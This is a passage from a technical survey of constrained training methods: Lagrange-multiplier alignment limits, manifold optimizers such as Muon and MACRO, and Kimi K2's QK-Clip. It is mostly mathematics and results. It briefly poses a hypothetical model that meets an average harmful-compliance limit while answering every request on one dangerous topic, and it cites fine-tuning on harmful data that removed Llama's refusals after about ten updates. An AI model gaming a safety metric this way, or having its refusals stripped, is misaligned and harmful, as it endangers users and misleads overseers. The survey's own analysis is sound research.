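For example, suppose a harmful answer has reward 1 and cost 1, and a refusal has 0 for both. The reference model produces each half the time, $\beta$ is 1, and at most 5 per cent of answers may be harmful. The odds of a harmful answer are $e^{1-\lambda}$, so $\lambda$ must be about 3.94. But a trained network only approximates the ideal distribution. If training leaves the exponent 0.5 too high, the harmful share is 8 per cent, and a fixed multiplier cannot correct this.

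*Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (2025) therefore restores the feedback. It trains the model for the current multiplier, measures the constraint on the trained model, adjusts the multiplier and repeats. It avoids simultaneous primal-dual updates because they may fail to converge. Its theory gives a bound on the remaining error that depends on how well the network can represent the ideal distribution. Like the one-shot experiments, its tests used models of about 7 billion weights. Repeating the alignment stage several times is feasible at that size but much harder to justify for a model with a trillion weights.

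Meta's Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), tested on a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model, uses no multipliers, so there are no multiplier step sizes to tune. Automatic judges, some of which are simple rules and others language models, check whether each sampled answer breaks a constraint. In one version, any answer that breaks one loses its reward, however helpful it is, so the requirement applies to each answer rather than to an average. However, the constraint acts only on the training signal, so the trained model can still produce forbidden answers. The judges can also miss violations during training.

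These methods limit, or try to limit, a number measured on a sample of the model's own answers, not the weights themselves. Any weights that give a good enough number are acceptable. This keeps memory use low, and a few limits can cover behaviour that no formula in the weights could describe. Most of the overhead comes from measurement, since a cost limit usually needs another scorer and, with PPO, a second network to estimate future costs. Either may be as large as the policy.

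The same freedom means that a model can satisfy a limit and still protect against some harms much less than others. If the limit allows a model to comply with 5 per cent of harmful requests, the model can refuse everything except one dangerous topic that makes up 5 per cent of the test, and comply with every request on that topic. Separate limits for each topic would help, but somebody has to identify the topics in advance. Ramirez and colleagues also concede that a constraint satisfied on training data may not hold on new data.

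### A multiplier for every weight

One recent method does apply multipliers to the weights themselves. Shrivastava, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SAMBAR*, fine-tuned π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. They wanted it to learn new tasks without access to data from old ones. Their starting constraint is that the weights equal their previous values, with one multiplier per weight. Taken literally, this forbids all learning, so they pull each weight towards an anchor $z$ between its current value $\theta$ and its old value $\theta_{\text{old}}$. With $\bar\Omega$ for the weight's estimated importance to old tasks and $\Omega$ for its importance to the new one,

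$$z = \frac{\Omega\,\theta + \bar\Omega\,\theta_{\text{old}}}{\Omega + \bar\Omega}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta - z = \frac{\bar\Omega}{\Omega + \bar\Omega}\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{old}}).$$

The second equation makes the violation $\theta - z$ zero only if the weight has returned to its old value or had no importance for old tasks. The anchor therefore changes how fast each multiplier grows but barely changes the feasible set. If training continued until the multipliers fully enforced the constraints, it would undo the new learning. SAMBAR succeeds because training stops before then, which makes it closer to a penalty that tightens over time than to a hard constraint.

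As such a penalty it works well. Shrivastava and colleagues prepared the model on 32 simulated tasks and then taught it three more in sequence. The figures are success rates after the last one:

| | 32 original tasks | First new task | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.9% | 0% | 60% | 84% |
| LoRA | 45.4% | 0% | 18% | 92% |
| Fixed penalty on all weights | 58.3% | 0% | 42% | 80% |
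| SAMBAR without importance | 89.8% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| SAMBAR | 88.2% | 84% | 70% | 82% |
| Mixing in old data | 95.4% | 100% | 98% | 88% |

On a real robot arm, SAMBAR succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts across six tasks, compared with 26 for the best alternative. In simulation, mixing in old data still worked better than SAMBAR, which matters if that data is still available.

The comparison with fixed penalties is less convincing. Shrivastava and colleagues gave the penalties and SAMBAR the same strength, 0.02, and describe the methods as differing only in which mechanism is active. But a multiplier accumulates, so if a weight stayed at a constant distance from its anchor for SAMBAR's 20,000 steps, the multiplier would end up pulling on it about 20,000 times as hard as the fixed penalty does at that distance. SAMBAR also trained for twice as many steps as the other supervised methods. A sweep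 over penalty strengths would show how much of SAMBAR's advantage comes from the adaptive multiplier and how much from a stronger pull.

SAMBAR also lacks the low memory use that makes multipliers attractive. For each weight, it stores the old value, a multiplier and two importance estimates. These four extra values would take 8.4 terabytes for Mistral Large 4 in 16-bit precision.

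## Pretraining experiments that fix the size or shape of weight matrices

Limiting the size or shape of a weight matrix takes far less memory than SAMBAR's four extra values per weight. Holding a matrix at a given length requires storing one number, and keeping it orthogonal requires no extra storage. Either limit can be restored with a known formula that uses only the matrix, without safety data, further passes through the network or stored gradients. Because each limit applies to a single matrix, a deeper network has more matrices to constrain, but the problem for each one stays the same size. Researchers can therefore test these constraints in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and have done so with models of more than a billion weights.

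### What Muon limits

If $M$ is the momentum for a weight matrix, Muon's orthogonalized update is

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,\text{msign}(M), \qquad \text{msign}(U\Sigma V^\top) = UV^\top.$$

The function msign sets every singular value to 1 and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. The update then changes the layer's output by at most $\eta$ times the length of the input, and to first order, no other update within that limit lowers the loss more. If $M$ has singular values of 10 and 0.1, a gradient step moves the weights 100 times as far along the first pair of singular vectors as along the second, while Muon moves them equally far along both.

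*Modular Manifolds*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that developers routinely normalize activations and updates but rarely weights. Muon on its own lets the weights grow because it limits the size of each update but not the sum of the updates.

### The limit implied by weight decay

Most developers control this growth with decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step. With a decay rate $\rho$ and $O_t = \text{msign}(M_t)$, Muon becomes

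$$W_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\rho)\,W_t - \eta\, O_t.$$

The spectral norm of $O_t$ is 1, so by the triangle inequality

$$\|W_{t+1}\|_2 - \frac1\rho \;\le\; (1 - \eta\rho)\left(\|W_t\|_2 - \frac1\rho\right).$$

A spectral norm that starts below $1/\rho$ therefore stays below it, and one that starts above it falls towards it. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (An, Li et al., 2026) cites several proofs that weight decay and bounded updates together keep the weights inside a ball. For AdamW, the same argument applies to each entry of the matrix, because Adam rescales each entry of the update separately. If no entry of the update exceeds 1 before the learning rate is applied, no weight ends up above $1/\rho$.

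This is a weaker guarantee than projection gives, because no step in the algorithm checks or restores the norm. At $\eta = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.1$, an excess over the bound takes about 350 steps to halve, and about 3,500 once the learning rate has fallen to a tenth of that. Entries of Adam's update can also exceed 1. With the common decay factors of 0.9 and 0.999 for its two running averages, an unlucky sequence of gradients can push an entry to about 7.3, which raises the worst-case limit on a weight from 10 to 73. Even 10 is a very loose limit for a matrix with 4,096 columns, whose weights typically start around 0.016.

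In practice, the norm settles at a level that depends on the learning rate. If Muon's updates are unrelated to the current weights, growth and decay balance when the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, reaches

$$\|W\|_F = \sqrt{\frac{\eta\, d}{2\rho}},$$

where $d$ is the smaller dimension of the matrix. With the settings above, the typical singular value is then about 0.32, far below the limit of 10. When the learning rate falls tenfold, this level falls by a factor of about 3, and the weights lag behind it. An and colleagues stress that training also passes through a long early phase in which neither the norm nor the relative size of the updates has settled.

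Rounding can remove the limit completely. BF16, a common 16-bit format, loses any change smaller than 1/510 of a weight. At $\eta = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.1$, weight decay changes each weight by 1/1000 of its value. If training applies the decay as a separate operation and stores the weights in BF16, every weight rounds back to its old value.

*Regularizing Optimizer Updates via Feasible-Set Projection* instead projects Adam's final update onto the half-space of directions that are perpendicular to the current weight vector or point inwards, and reports better generalization than AdamW. But by Pythagoras' theorem, even a perpendicular step lengthens the vector slightly. A vector of length 1 grows to 1.41 after 10,000 perpendicular steps of length 0.01. To hold the norm fixed, the optimizer also has to correct the weights after each step.

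### Manifold Muon

Manifold optimizers include this correction. The weights that satisfy the constraint form a curved surface that is almost flat near any point. The flat approximation at a point is called the tangent space. The optimizer takes the best step within the tangent space, then moves the weights the short distance back to the surface. This second move is called retraction.

Thinking Machines starts with a vector $w$ of length 1. The best step has length $\eta$ and points opposite to the part of the gradient $g$ that is perpendicular to $w$. The retraction then divides the updated vector by $\sqrt{1 + \eta^2}$ to restore its length to 1. With $w = (1, 0)$, $g = (3, 4)$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the step is $(0, -0.1)$ and the new vector is about $(0.995, -0.100)$. An ordinary step of length 0.1 against the gradient, followed by rescaling, gives about $(0.996, -0.085)$. The vector turns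 by only about 0.085 radians because part of the step shortened it. Staying in the tangent space makes the learning rate almost equal to the distance the weights move.

For matrices, Thinking Machines use the Stiefel manifold, which consists of the matrices with $W^\top W = I$. All their singular values are 1, so if the matrix has at least as many rows as columns, it preserves the length of every input. The best step $A$ solves

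$$\min_A\; \langle G, A\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|A\|_2 \le \eta, \quad A^\top W + W^\top A = 0,$$

where $G$ is the gradient or momentum and $\langle G, A\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Without the last condition, the answer is Muon's update. With it, the answer has the form

$$A = -\eta\,\text{msign}(G + WS)$$

for a symmetric matrix $S$ of Lagrange multipliers. A matrix with 4,096 columns needs about 8.4 million of them. Manifold Muon finds $S$ by dual ascent, repeatedly measuring how far $A$ is from the tangent space and adjusting $S$ accordingly. This inner problem is convex, so multipliers are much more reliable here than when they constrain a whole network. The retraction replaces $W + A$ with $\text{msign}(W + A)$.

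Stopping the inner loop early makes the step slightly worse, but the retraction still makes the matrix orthogonal, as accurately as msign can be computed. The drawback is the extra computation, because each round of dual ascent needs its own orthogonalization. With 20 rounds, every matrix needs about 22 orthogonalizations per training step, compared with one for Muon.

Thinking Machines tested the method on a small network trained for under a minute to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Over three random seeds, the method reached higher accuracy than AdamW but took longer per step, and the trained weight matrices had singular values close to 1. Thinking Machines describes the experiment as a sanity check and suggests shortening the steps by running fewer rounds or carrying the multipliers over between training steps.

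### A formula for the inner problem

Several researchers looked for a faster solution. A post on Franz Louis Cesista's blog, leloykun, compares four iterative methods. They performed about equally well on full-rank gradients, but the simplest, which alternates between two projections, did worse than the others on rank-deficient ones. According to the post, the simple method is already optimal for square matrices after one round of projecting the gradient onto the tangent space and then orthogonalizing the result. Only rectangular matrices need more rounds, and in transformers these include the matrices in the feed-forward layers, which hold a large share of the weights.

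Solonko, Molozhavenko and Rakhuba (2026), in *Muon on the Stiefel Manifold Admits an Exact Closed-Form Update*, remove the loop for rectangular matrices too. Their solution is

$$N = \tfrac12\left(GW^\top - WG^\top\right), \qquad A = -\eta\,\text{msign}(N)\,W.$$

The matrix $N$ is skew-symmetric, meaning that transposing it reverses its sign, and so is $\text{msign}(N)$ when $N$ is invertible. Multiplying $W$ by a skew-symmetric matrix gives a tangent direction, because such a matrix describes an infinitesimal rotation. The harder part of the proof shows that every tangent step of spectral norm at most 1 comes from a skew-symmetric matrix whose spectral norm is also at most 1, so searching only over rotations does not miss a better step. For $w = (1, 0)$ and $g = (3, 4)$, $N$ has the rows $(0, -2)$ and $(2, 0)$, $\text{msign}(N)$ has the rows $(0, -1)$ and $(1, 0)$, and the direction of the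 step is $(0, -1)$, as before.

The formula replaces about 20 orthogonalizations with one, but the matrix to orthogonalize may be larger. If $W$ is $m \times n$ with $m \geq n$, then $N$ is $m \times m$. For a 16,384 by 4,096 feed-forward matrix, $N$ has 268 million entries, four times as many as $W$. When $m$ is at least $2n$, Solonko and colleagues reduce the problem to a $2n \times 2n$ matrix. Counting only the matrix products in each Newton–Schulz round, the better of the two versions takes at most about four times as many operations as Muon, and about twice as many for this feed-forward matrix.

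Solonko and colleagues prove that their algorithm, Skewon, converges on smooth nonconvex losses. The proof assumes exact gradients and exact orthogonalization, but pretraining uses noisy momentum and Newton–Schulz approximations. They measured speed and accuracy on a desktop processor, using random matrices with dimensions such as 64 by 32, and trained no network. The saving in computation follows from the algebra, but its size on GPUs is still unknown.

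### Different constraints for different layers

Yoshihara (2026), in *Different Layers, Different Manifolds*, used manifold Muon to pretrain GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, on about 3.3 billion tokens of web text. The study compared the Stiefel constraint with a weaker one called DGram, which keeps the columns of a matrix perpendicular but lets them have any length. Attention and feed-forward matrices could have different constraints:

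| Attention | Feed-forward | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.386 |
| Stiefel | Stiefel | 3.368 |
| Stiefel | DGram | 3.354 |
| DGram | DGram | Unstable |
| DGram | Stiefel | Unstable |

The best combination lowered perplexity by about 3 per cent compared with unconstrained Muon. In both unstable runs, the largest singular value of the attention matrices grew extremely rapidly.

Yoshihara explains the instability through the attention logits. If tokens $i$ and $j$ have the vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, and each attention head has dimension $d$, the logit is

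$$z_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q W_K^\top x_j}{\sqrt d}.$$

When neither weight matrix can lengthen a vector and no token vector is longer than $R$, the logit stays between $-R^2/\sqrt d$ and $R^2/\sqrt d$. If the spectral norms of both matrices grow to 10, logits can become 100 times larger. Attention then concentrates on single tokens. With 1,024 tokens and one logit 15 higher than the rest, the other tokens together receive at most 0.03 per cent of the attention, and the gradient through the attention weights is nearly zero. Feed-forward layers apply their nonlinear function to each number separately, so one large value does not suppress the others in the same way.

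This explanation is plausible, and it involves the same growth in logits that the Kimi Team's clipping counters. But Yoshihara did not measure the logits and ran each configuration only once, with one random seed and shared settings. Unconstrained Muon used weight decay, while nothing limited the growth of the DGram matrices. Yoshihara acknowledges that weight decay or a different learning rate might have stabilized them.

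The retraction for DGram may also have contributed. It computes the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$ and returns $UV^\top\Sigma$. Software normally lists singular values from largest to smallest, so the first column of the result is always the longest. For example, a diagonal matrix with the entries 1 and 2 already satisfies the constraint, but the formula changes the entries to 2 and 1. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the run that used the same formula on the feed-forward matrices stayed stable. The study is good evidence that a constraint can still allow weights to move in a dangerous direction, but weaker evidence about which constraint suits which layer.

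### From bounded matrices to a bounded network

A cap on singular values is less strict than the Stiefel constraint, because it lets a matrix shrink some inputs. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) uses such caps to limit the Lipschitz constant of a whole transformer, which is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. According to leloykun, a co-author's blog, Muon updates the weights freely, and whenever a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns gets a singular value above $\sqrt{m/n}$, the method brings it back under the cap. One way to do this is to approximate the spectral-norm projection with Newton–Schulz iterations.

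Capping every matrix does not by itself usefully limit how much the network's output can change. In most transformers, each attention or feed-forward block adds its output to its input. Pethick notes that if a block has a Lipschitz constant of $L$, the sum can have a constant as large as $1 + L$, and these factors multiply from block to block. Twelve layers contain 24 blocks, so even if every block has $L = 1$, the bound for the network is $2^{24}$, or about 17 million. This bound is correct but too loose to rule out a tiny change in the input completely altering the output. Replacing each sum with a weighted average of the block's input and output keeps the bound at 1 but changes the architecture. The inputs to attention also need to be normalized, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

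Gated feed-forward layers need a further constraint. The common SwiGLU design multiplies the outputs of two matrices entry by entry, so a change in one is magnified by the size of the other. Pethick's bound for such a layer depends on the spectral norm and the length of the longest row, so he caps both.

Pethick tested how much accuracy these limits allow, using a single SwiGLU layer with 64 inputs and a synthetic ten-class task. The test measured robustness by the certified radius, the distance an input can move before the bound stops guaranteeing the same answer. Among models with at least 70 per cent accuracy, Muon with a spectral cap certified a radius 1.6 times as large as Adam with a cap on each entry. Adding the row cap increased the radius by another factor of 1.2 and raised the best accuracy from 77.1 to 79.3 per cent. The row cap did not help when the labels came from a network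 that used only eight rows of each matrix. These results show that the right geometry can reduce the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in one layer, where bounds do not multiply from block to block.

### Fixing the norm with one loop or two

The simplest manifold constraints fix one number per matrix. On the Frobenius sphere, every matrix has the same Frobenius norm $R$, and on the spectral sphere, the same spectral norm. Three recent optimizers for these spheres differ mainly in one number. Let $\Theta$ be the direction that points straight out of the sphere at $W$. On the Frobenius sphere this is $W$ itself, and on the spectral sphere it is $u_1 v_1^\top$, the product of the leading singular vectors. Each optimizer computes

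$$O = \text{msign}(M + \lambda\,\Theta),$$

takes a step against $O$ and rescales the result to the required norm.

Hyperball optimization, which Wen, Dang and colleagues introduced in 2026, sets $\lambda = 0$. Its Muon version, MuonH, orthogonalizes the momentum as usual and then restores the matrix's initial Frobenius norm. MACRO, the optimizer that An and colleagues propose, chooses $\lambda$ so that $M + \lambda\Theta$ has no outward component. Computing this $\lambda$ requires only an inner product on the Frobenius sphere, and the leading singular vectors on the spectral sphere.

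Orthogonalization can tilt the direction slightly outwards or inwards again. For example, suppose $W$ is diagonal with entries 0.8 and 0.6. The diagonal matrix with entries 0.6 and −0.8 is perpendicular to $W$, but msign changes those entries to 1 and −1, which reduces the angle to $W$ from 90 to 82 degrees.

Spectral Sphere Optimization (SSO), which Xie, Luo and colleagues also published in 2026, uses bisection to find the $\lambda$ that makes $O$ itself tangent. This search makes SSO a double-loop method, with one orthogonalization for each value tried, whereas MACRO and MuonH need no inner loop.

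The final rescaling is an exact projection on the Frobenius sphere. On the spectral sphere, an exact projection would require a singular value decomposition, so An and colleagues divide the whole matrix by its spectral norm instead. The result satisfies the constraint but is not the nearest matrix that does. For example, if $R = 1$ and the singular values are 1.02 and 0.5, projection would only reduce the first to 1, while division also reduces the second to about 0.49.

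An and colleagues prove that MACRO converges at the usual rate for unconstrained training. Their proof needs an extra assumption for the spectral sphere, because the sphere has no well-defined tangent space at matrices whose two largest singular values are equal.

They then compared the methods on language models with the architecture of Qwen3, training each on 40 tokens per weight. Because they wanted to try both spheres with every method, they also built a spectral version of MuonH and a Frobenius version of SSO, called FSO. The table gives validation perplexity, averaged over five random seeds, where lower is better:

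| | 240 million weights | 600 million | 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 20.72 | 15.37 | 12.99 |
| MuonH, Frobenius | 20.55 | 15.23 | 12.92 |
| MuonH, spectral | 20.63 | 15.33 | 12.88 |
| FSO | 20.98 | 15.33 | – |
| SSO | 20.59 | 15.32 | – |
| MACRO, Frobenius | 20.58 | 15.29 | 12.85 |
| MACRO, spectral | 20.50 | 15.30 | 12.90 |

At 1.2 billion weights, MACRO on the Frobenius sphere reached a perplexity of 12.85, about 1 per cent lower than Muon's 12.99. The reported spread between seeds was below 0.01 for both, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Going from 600 million to 1.2 billion weights takes four times the computation and lowered Muon's perplexity from 15.37 to 12.99. At that rate, Muon would need about 9 per cent more computation to reach 12.85.

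MACRO achieves this with 1.6 per cent more training time than Muon. Its model FLOPs utilization was 39.06 per cent on the Frobenius sphere and 35.15 per cent on the spectral one, compared with 20.72 per cent for FSO and 14.35 per cent for SSO. If training time varies inversely with these figures, the spectral version of MACRO takes about 13 per cent longer than Muon, FSO nearly twice as long and SSO 2.8 times as long. An and colleagues ran all the methods without specialized GPU code, which double-loop methods particularly need. They omitted SSO and FSO at 1.2 billion weights because they lacked that code and sufficient computing resources. Better code would probably narrow the gap considerably, though SSO would still have to orthogonalize each matrix several times.

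SSO's extra work brought no visible benefit. At 600 million weights, its perplexity was 15.32, against 15.30 for MACRO on the same sphere. The choice of $\lambda$ seems to matter little as long as the optimizer restores the norm. Neither of the two spheres was clearly better. An and colleagues write that the Frobenius constraint did better at all three sizes, but the spectral version of MACRO was ahead at 240 million weights. MACRO also didn't clearly beat MuonH, which has no convergence proof but had the lowest perplexity at 600 million weights. The best-supported conclusion is that fixing the norm helps a little, whichever of these methods one uses.

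Pethick also found that MuonH reached a loss 0.018 lower than Muon did in a four-layer model trained on Shakespeare's text. He cautions that part of the gain may come from different starting weights, because MuonH cannot start a matrix at zero. He reports that Marin, an open project, used MuonH in a large run and still saw the norms of its attention gates grow, so it added weight decay to the gates. MuonH presumably did not hold those weights at a fixed norm, so a developer has to check which matrices a constraint covers.

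### Why a fixed norm helps

An and colleagues traced the benefit to the relative size of the updates. On the Frobenius sphere, each step rotates a matrix by about $\eta$ radians throughout training. With weight decay, the rotation per step becomes similarly steady only after a long early phase. Fixing the norm makes weight decay redundant, and adding it changed MACRO's validation loss by at most 0.001.

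Fixed norms also partly replace normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. In a model with 330 million weights, An and colleagues removed the standard trainable normalization layers and kept only a few that have no trainable weights. Muon's best loss was then 2.813, compared with 2.758 for MACRO on the Frobenius sphere and 2.739 on the spectral sphere. At the highest learning rate, Muon diverged, while both versions of MACRO stayed stable.

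The permitted norm hardly matters when the normalization layers are in place. An and colleagues varied the radius of the Frobenius sphere tenfold in a network with 600 million weights, and perplexity stayed between 15.30 and 15.33. The normalization layers compensated for larger norms by learning smaller scaling factors. Developers therefore don't need to search for the right radius, and fixing the norm barely restricts what the network can compute.

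The largest difference appeared at low precision. Developers usually keep the main copy of the weights in 32 bits, because rounding to 16 bits erases small updates. When An and colleagues stored the weights, gradients and optimizer state in BF16, Muon's validation loss rose by 1.15 at 240 million weights, which more than triples perplexity, and by 0.94 at 600 million. MACRO's loss rose by 0.02 at both sizes on the Frobenius sphere, and by 0.03 and 0.05 on the spectral sphere.

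They attribute Muon's failure to the rounding of weight decay. Rounding erased the decay from the first step onward, and after about 2,500 steps one attention matrix had reached a Frobenius norm of 129. A typical update was then about 1/400 as large as the weights, so rounding removed much of it as well. In MACRO, the ratio of update size to weight size equals the learning rate. If weights and updates are independent and normally distributed, rounding preserves about 98 per cent of the update's size at $\eta = 0.01$, 71 per cent at 0.002 and 25 per cent at 0.0005. Rounding therefore shrinks MACRO's updates mainly late in training, when the learning rate is low.

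For a model the size of Mistral Large 4, storing the main copy of the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 would save 2.1 terabytes. This saving could be a better reason to fix the norm than the 1 per cent lower perplexity. But there are other ways to avoid losing small updates at 16 bits, such as rounding up or down at random so that the updates are preserved on average, and An and colleagues did not compare MACRO with them.

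### What a matrix norm leaves open

A limit on a matrix's norm restricts only its size, so models that behave very differently can satisfy it equally well. MuonH keeps each matrix at the norm it had before training, so a random network that produces gibberish satisfies the constraint as exactly as the trained model. Multiplying a matrix by −1 preserves its norm and orthogonality but would normally ruin the model.

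Such a limit would also do little to protect refusals. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, about ten updates on harmful data were enough to make Llama answer nearly every harmful request. Restoring each matrix's norm afterward would probably have changed those updates very little, because an update to millions of weights is usually almost perpendicular to the weights. The constraint also allows large changes. At a learning rate of 0.01, a matrix that keeps turning in the same direction can meet the constraint at every step and still be perpendicular to its starting point after 157 steps and on the opposite side of the sphere after 314.

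A limit on the distance from the starting weights would be more relevant to refusals, and AsFT may work mainly by keeping that distance small. The pretraining experiments do not test this, because An et al. and Yoshihara judge their models by loss on held-out text, and a newly pretrained model has not yet had any safety training.

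## What the largest training runs report

The largest model in the manifold experiments had 1.2 billion weights. In models with several hundred billion weights, each matrix is split across processors, and the time an operation takes depends heavily on which numbers each processor already holds.

Adam computes the new value of a weight from that weight's own gradient and running averages, so a processor that stores a thousandth of a matrix can update its share without the rest of the matrix. Muon's orthogonalization needs the whole matrix. A feed-forward matrix in Llama 3 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, has 53,248 rows and 16,384 columns. If 1,024 processors share it, each holds 1.7 megabytes of it in 16-bit precision. Before one of them can orthogonalize the matrix, it has to receive the other 1.7 gigabytes.

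### The extra arithmetic

Keller Jordan, one of Muon's creators, estimated the extra arithmetic for a model of this size. Muon's usual Newton–Schulz iteration is

$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^\top)X + c\,(XX^\top)^2X, \qquad a = 3.4445,\; b = -4.7750,\; c = 2.0315.$$

For a matrix with shorter side $m$ and longer side $n$, each round takes at most $6nm^2$ operations. Training the same matrix on a batch of $B$ tokens takes about $6nmB$. With $T$ rounds, the overhead is therefore at most

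$$\frac{6Tnm^2}{6nmB} = \frac{Tm}{B} = \frac{5 \times 16{,}384}{16{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.5\%$$

for Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained with 16 million tokens per batch.

Five rounds are enough partly because Muon doesn't need an exact result. These coefficients raise a singular value of 0.01 to 0.70 in five rounds, whereas the simplest version of the iteration leaves it below 0.08. But they also turn a value of 1 into 0.70, and others can end up at 1.2, so the update's spectral norm can exceed its limit by about 20 per cent. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten rounds gave more accurate orthogonalization but not a better model.

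The estimate also assumes that every token passes through every matrix. This is false in a mixture of experts, and *Dion2* (2025) points out that orthogonalization therefore takes a larger share of the compute. Kimi K2 sends each token through 8 of its 384 experts, so an average expert processes 1/48 of the batch. The shorter side of an expert matrix is 2,048. With 16 million tokens per batch, the overhead for these matrices would be up to $5 \times 2{,}048 \times 48 / 16{,}000{,}000$, or about 3 per cent.

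### Why the time can be much longer

Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI used Muon to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Each processor stored its own share of the momentum. At every step it gathered the full momentum matrix, orthogonalized it, and kept only the part it needed.

With AdamW, processors exchange about eight bytes per weight at each step, four to combine the gradients and four to distribute the new weights. Gathering the matrices for Muon adds at most two more bytes per weight. Liu and colleagues therefore calculated that Muon requires up to 1.25 times as much communication as AdamW, but they did not measure this. They say that the optimizer usually takes 1 to 3 per cent as long as the forward and backward passes, and that they noticed no slowdown compared with AdamW.

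In this scheme, processors that share a matrix all repeat the same calculation. *Dion* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much time that would add to training Llama 3 405B. Meta split the model's layers into 16 groups and gave each group 1,024 processors for every copy of the weights. Each group has about 24 feed-forward matrices, and one Nvidia H100 processor takes about a second to orthogonalize each matrix. That would add about 24 seconds to each of about a million steps, or 278 days. Jordan's 0.5 per cent likewise becomes about 500 per cent when 1,024 processors repeat the calculation. Nobody carried out this run, and the estimate covers only the duplicated arithmetic, so communication would add more time.

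The Motif developers remove the duplication by giving each matrix to a single processor, and NVIDIA describes a similar system that distributes whole layers. In the Llama example, however, 24 processors would work for a second while 1,000 others waited. If 24 seconds is about 500 per cent of an ordinary step, that step takes about 5 seconds, so the one-second wait adds about 20 per cent rather than 0.5 per cent.

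The matrices must also be sent to the processors that work on them. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on a language model of that name, reports that when each processor gathered its assigned matrices separately, the overlapping transfers congested the network in training across many machines. The main runs instead used a coordinated exchange in which all the processors send and receive pieces together.

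Careful engineering can recover most of the lost time. *DMuon* (2026), by a team at X Square Robot, reports step times within 2 per cent of AdamW's on average after its developers removed duplicated work, balanced the load and overlapped communication with training. Needing fewer steps can make up for a small slowdown in each one. Liu and colleagues found that, in models with up to 1.5 billion weights, Muon needed about 52 per cent of AdamW's computation to reach the same loss.

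### Avoiding the full matrix

Dion, the optimizer that Ahn and colleagues propose, never assembles the matrix on one processor. It multiplies the momentum $B$ by $Q$, a matrix with only $r$ columns kept from the previous step. It makes the columns of the product perpendicular to each other to get $P$, computes $R = B^\top P$, and rescales the columns of $R$ to length 1 to get the new $Q$. The update is proportional to $PQ^\top$. Each processor can do these multiplications on its own pieces of the matrices and exchange only the thin results.

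When all the forms of sharding that Ahn and colleagues consider are combined, Adam exchanges 872 million numbers per step for the Llama matrix, Muon 2.6 billion, and Dion with $r = 1{,}024$ about 162 million. But each Dion step can change the matrix along only 1,024 directions, while Muon can use all 16,384. The part of the gradient that Dion's update leaves out stays in the momentum for later steps.

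Ahn and colleagues tested Dion on models with up to 3 billion weights. At that size, updates with a rank of a half or a quarter of the model's width roughly matched Muon, and those with a rank of a sixteenth came close. The gap narrowed as models grew, which is encouraging, but a trend up to 3 billion weights is weak evidence about models with a trillion.

Kimi K2 shows that Muon itself can work at a trillion weights. *Dion3* (2026) attributes this to favourable circumstances. Older versions of the training software happened to split the optimizer state so that most matrices stayed whole, but newer versions have dropped that layout. Kimi K2's matrices are also small. By the operation counts in *Dion*, orthogonalizing one of its expert matrices takes an eighth as many operations per weight as orthogonalizing the Llama matrix, and there are about 69,000 expert matrices to divide among the processors.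 Moonshot AI also assigned different layers and experts to different processors, which spread Muon's work with little communication. A developer whose model has a few very wide layers could not assume the same result.

### Capping attention scores in Kimi K2

Liu and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on 100 billion tokens and saw some weights grow too large under plain Muon. The loss fell faster at first without weight decay, but adding weight decay gave a lower final loss.

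Attention logits remained a problem. When the Kimi Team trained a mixture of experts with 53 billion weights using plain Muon, the largest logit soon exceeded 1,000. For Kimi K2, which has 1.04 trillion weights, they added QK-Clip. The forward pass already computes the logits, so the computer records the largest one, $S$, for each attention head. After the optimizer's step, it rescales that head's query and key matrices:

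$$W_Q \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma}\,W_Q, \qquad W_K \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma}\,W_K, \qquad \gamma = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{S}\right),$$

where $\tau = 100$. A logit is the inner product of a query and a key, so it shrinks by the factor $\gamma$. If the largest logit is 160, $\gamma$ is 0.625 and the computer multiplies each matrix by 0.79.

In Kimi K2's attention, all the heads in a layer share the part of each key that carries the token's position. Rescaling that part for one head would affect the others, so QK-Clip makes an exception: it leaves the shared part unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query by the full $\gamma$.

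QK-Clip checks every head at every step, but it corrects violations rather than preventing them. It uses logits computed before the latest update, on the batch that led to that update. The update may raise the logits further, and the next batch may contain a pair of tokens with a higher score. However, the correction acts in a single step, whereas a Lagrange multiplier builds up gradually. In the published curve for Kimi K2, the largest logit quickly rises to the cap of 100, stays there, and falls to a lower, stable range after about 30 per cent of training. The Kimi Team never had to adjust the cap.

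QK-Clip constrains only a small part of Kimi K2. The model has 61 layers with 64 heads each, so the method tracks 3,904 maxima, one per head. If the heads have the same dimensions as in DeepSeek-V3, whose attention design Kimi K2 follows, QK-Clip can rescale about 1.4 billion weights, or 0.14 per cent of the model. *Motif 3* describes a second use of the method and calls the extra work in the forward pass negligible, because the attention software already tracks the maxima.

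The evidence that QK-Clip stabilized Kimi K2 is good but indirect. The largest logit stayed within the intended cap, and the loss had no spikes. *Kimi K2* also reports that clipping did not worsen the loss in smaller experiments. But the run with exploding logits used a model one-twentieth the size, and the Kimi Team say only that logits above 1,000 usually lead to instability. The comparison can't show whether Kimi K2 would have failed without the cap.

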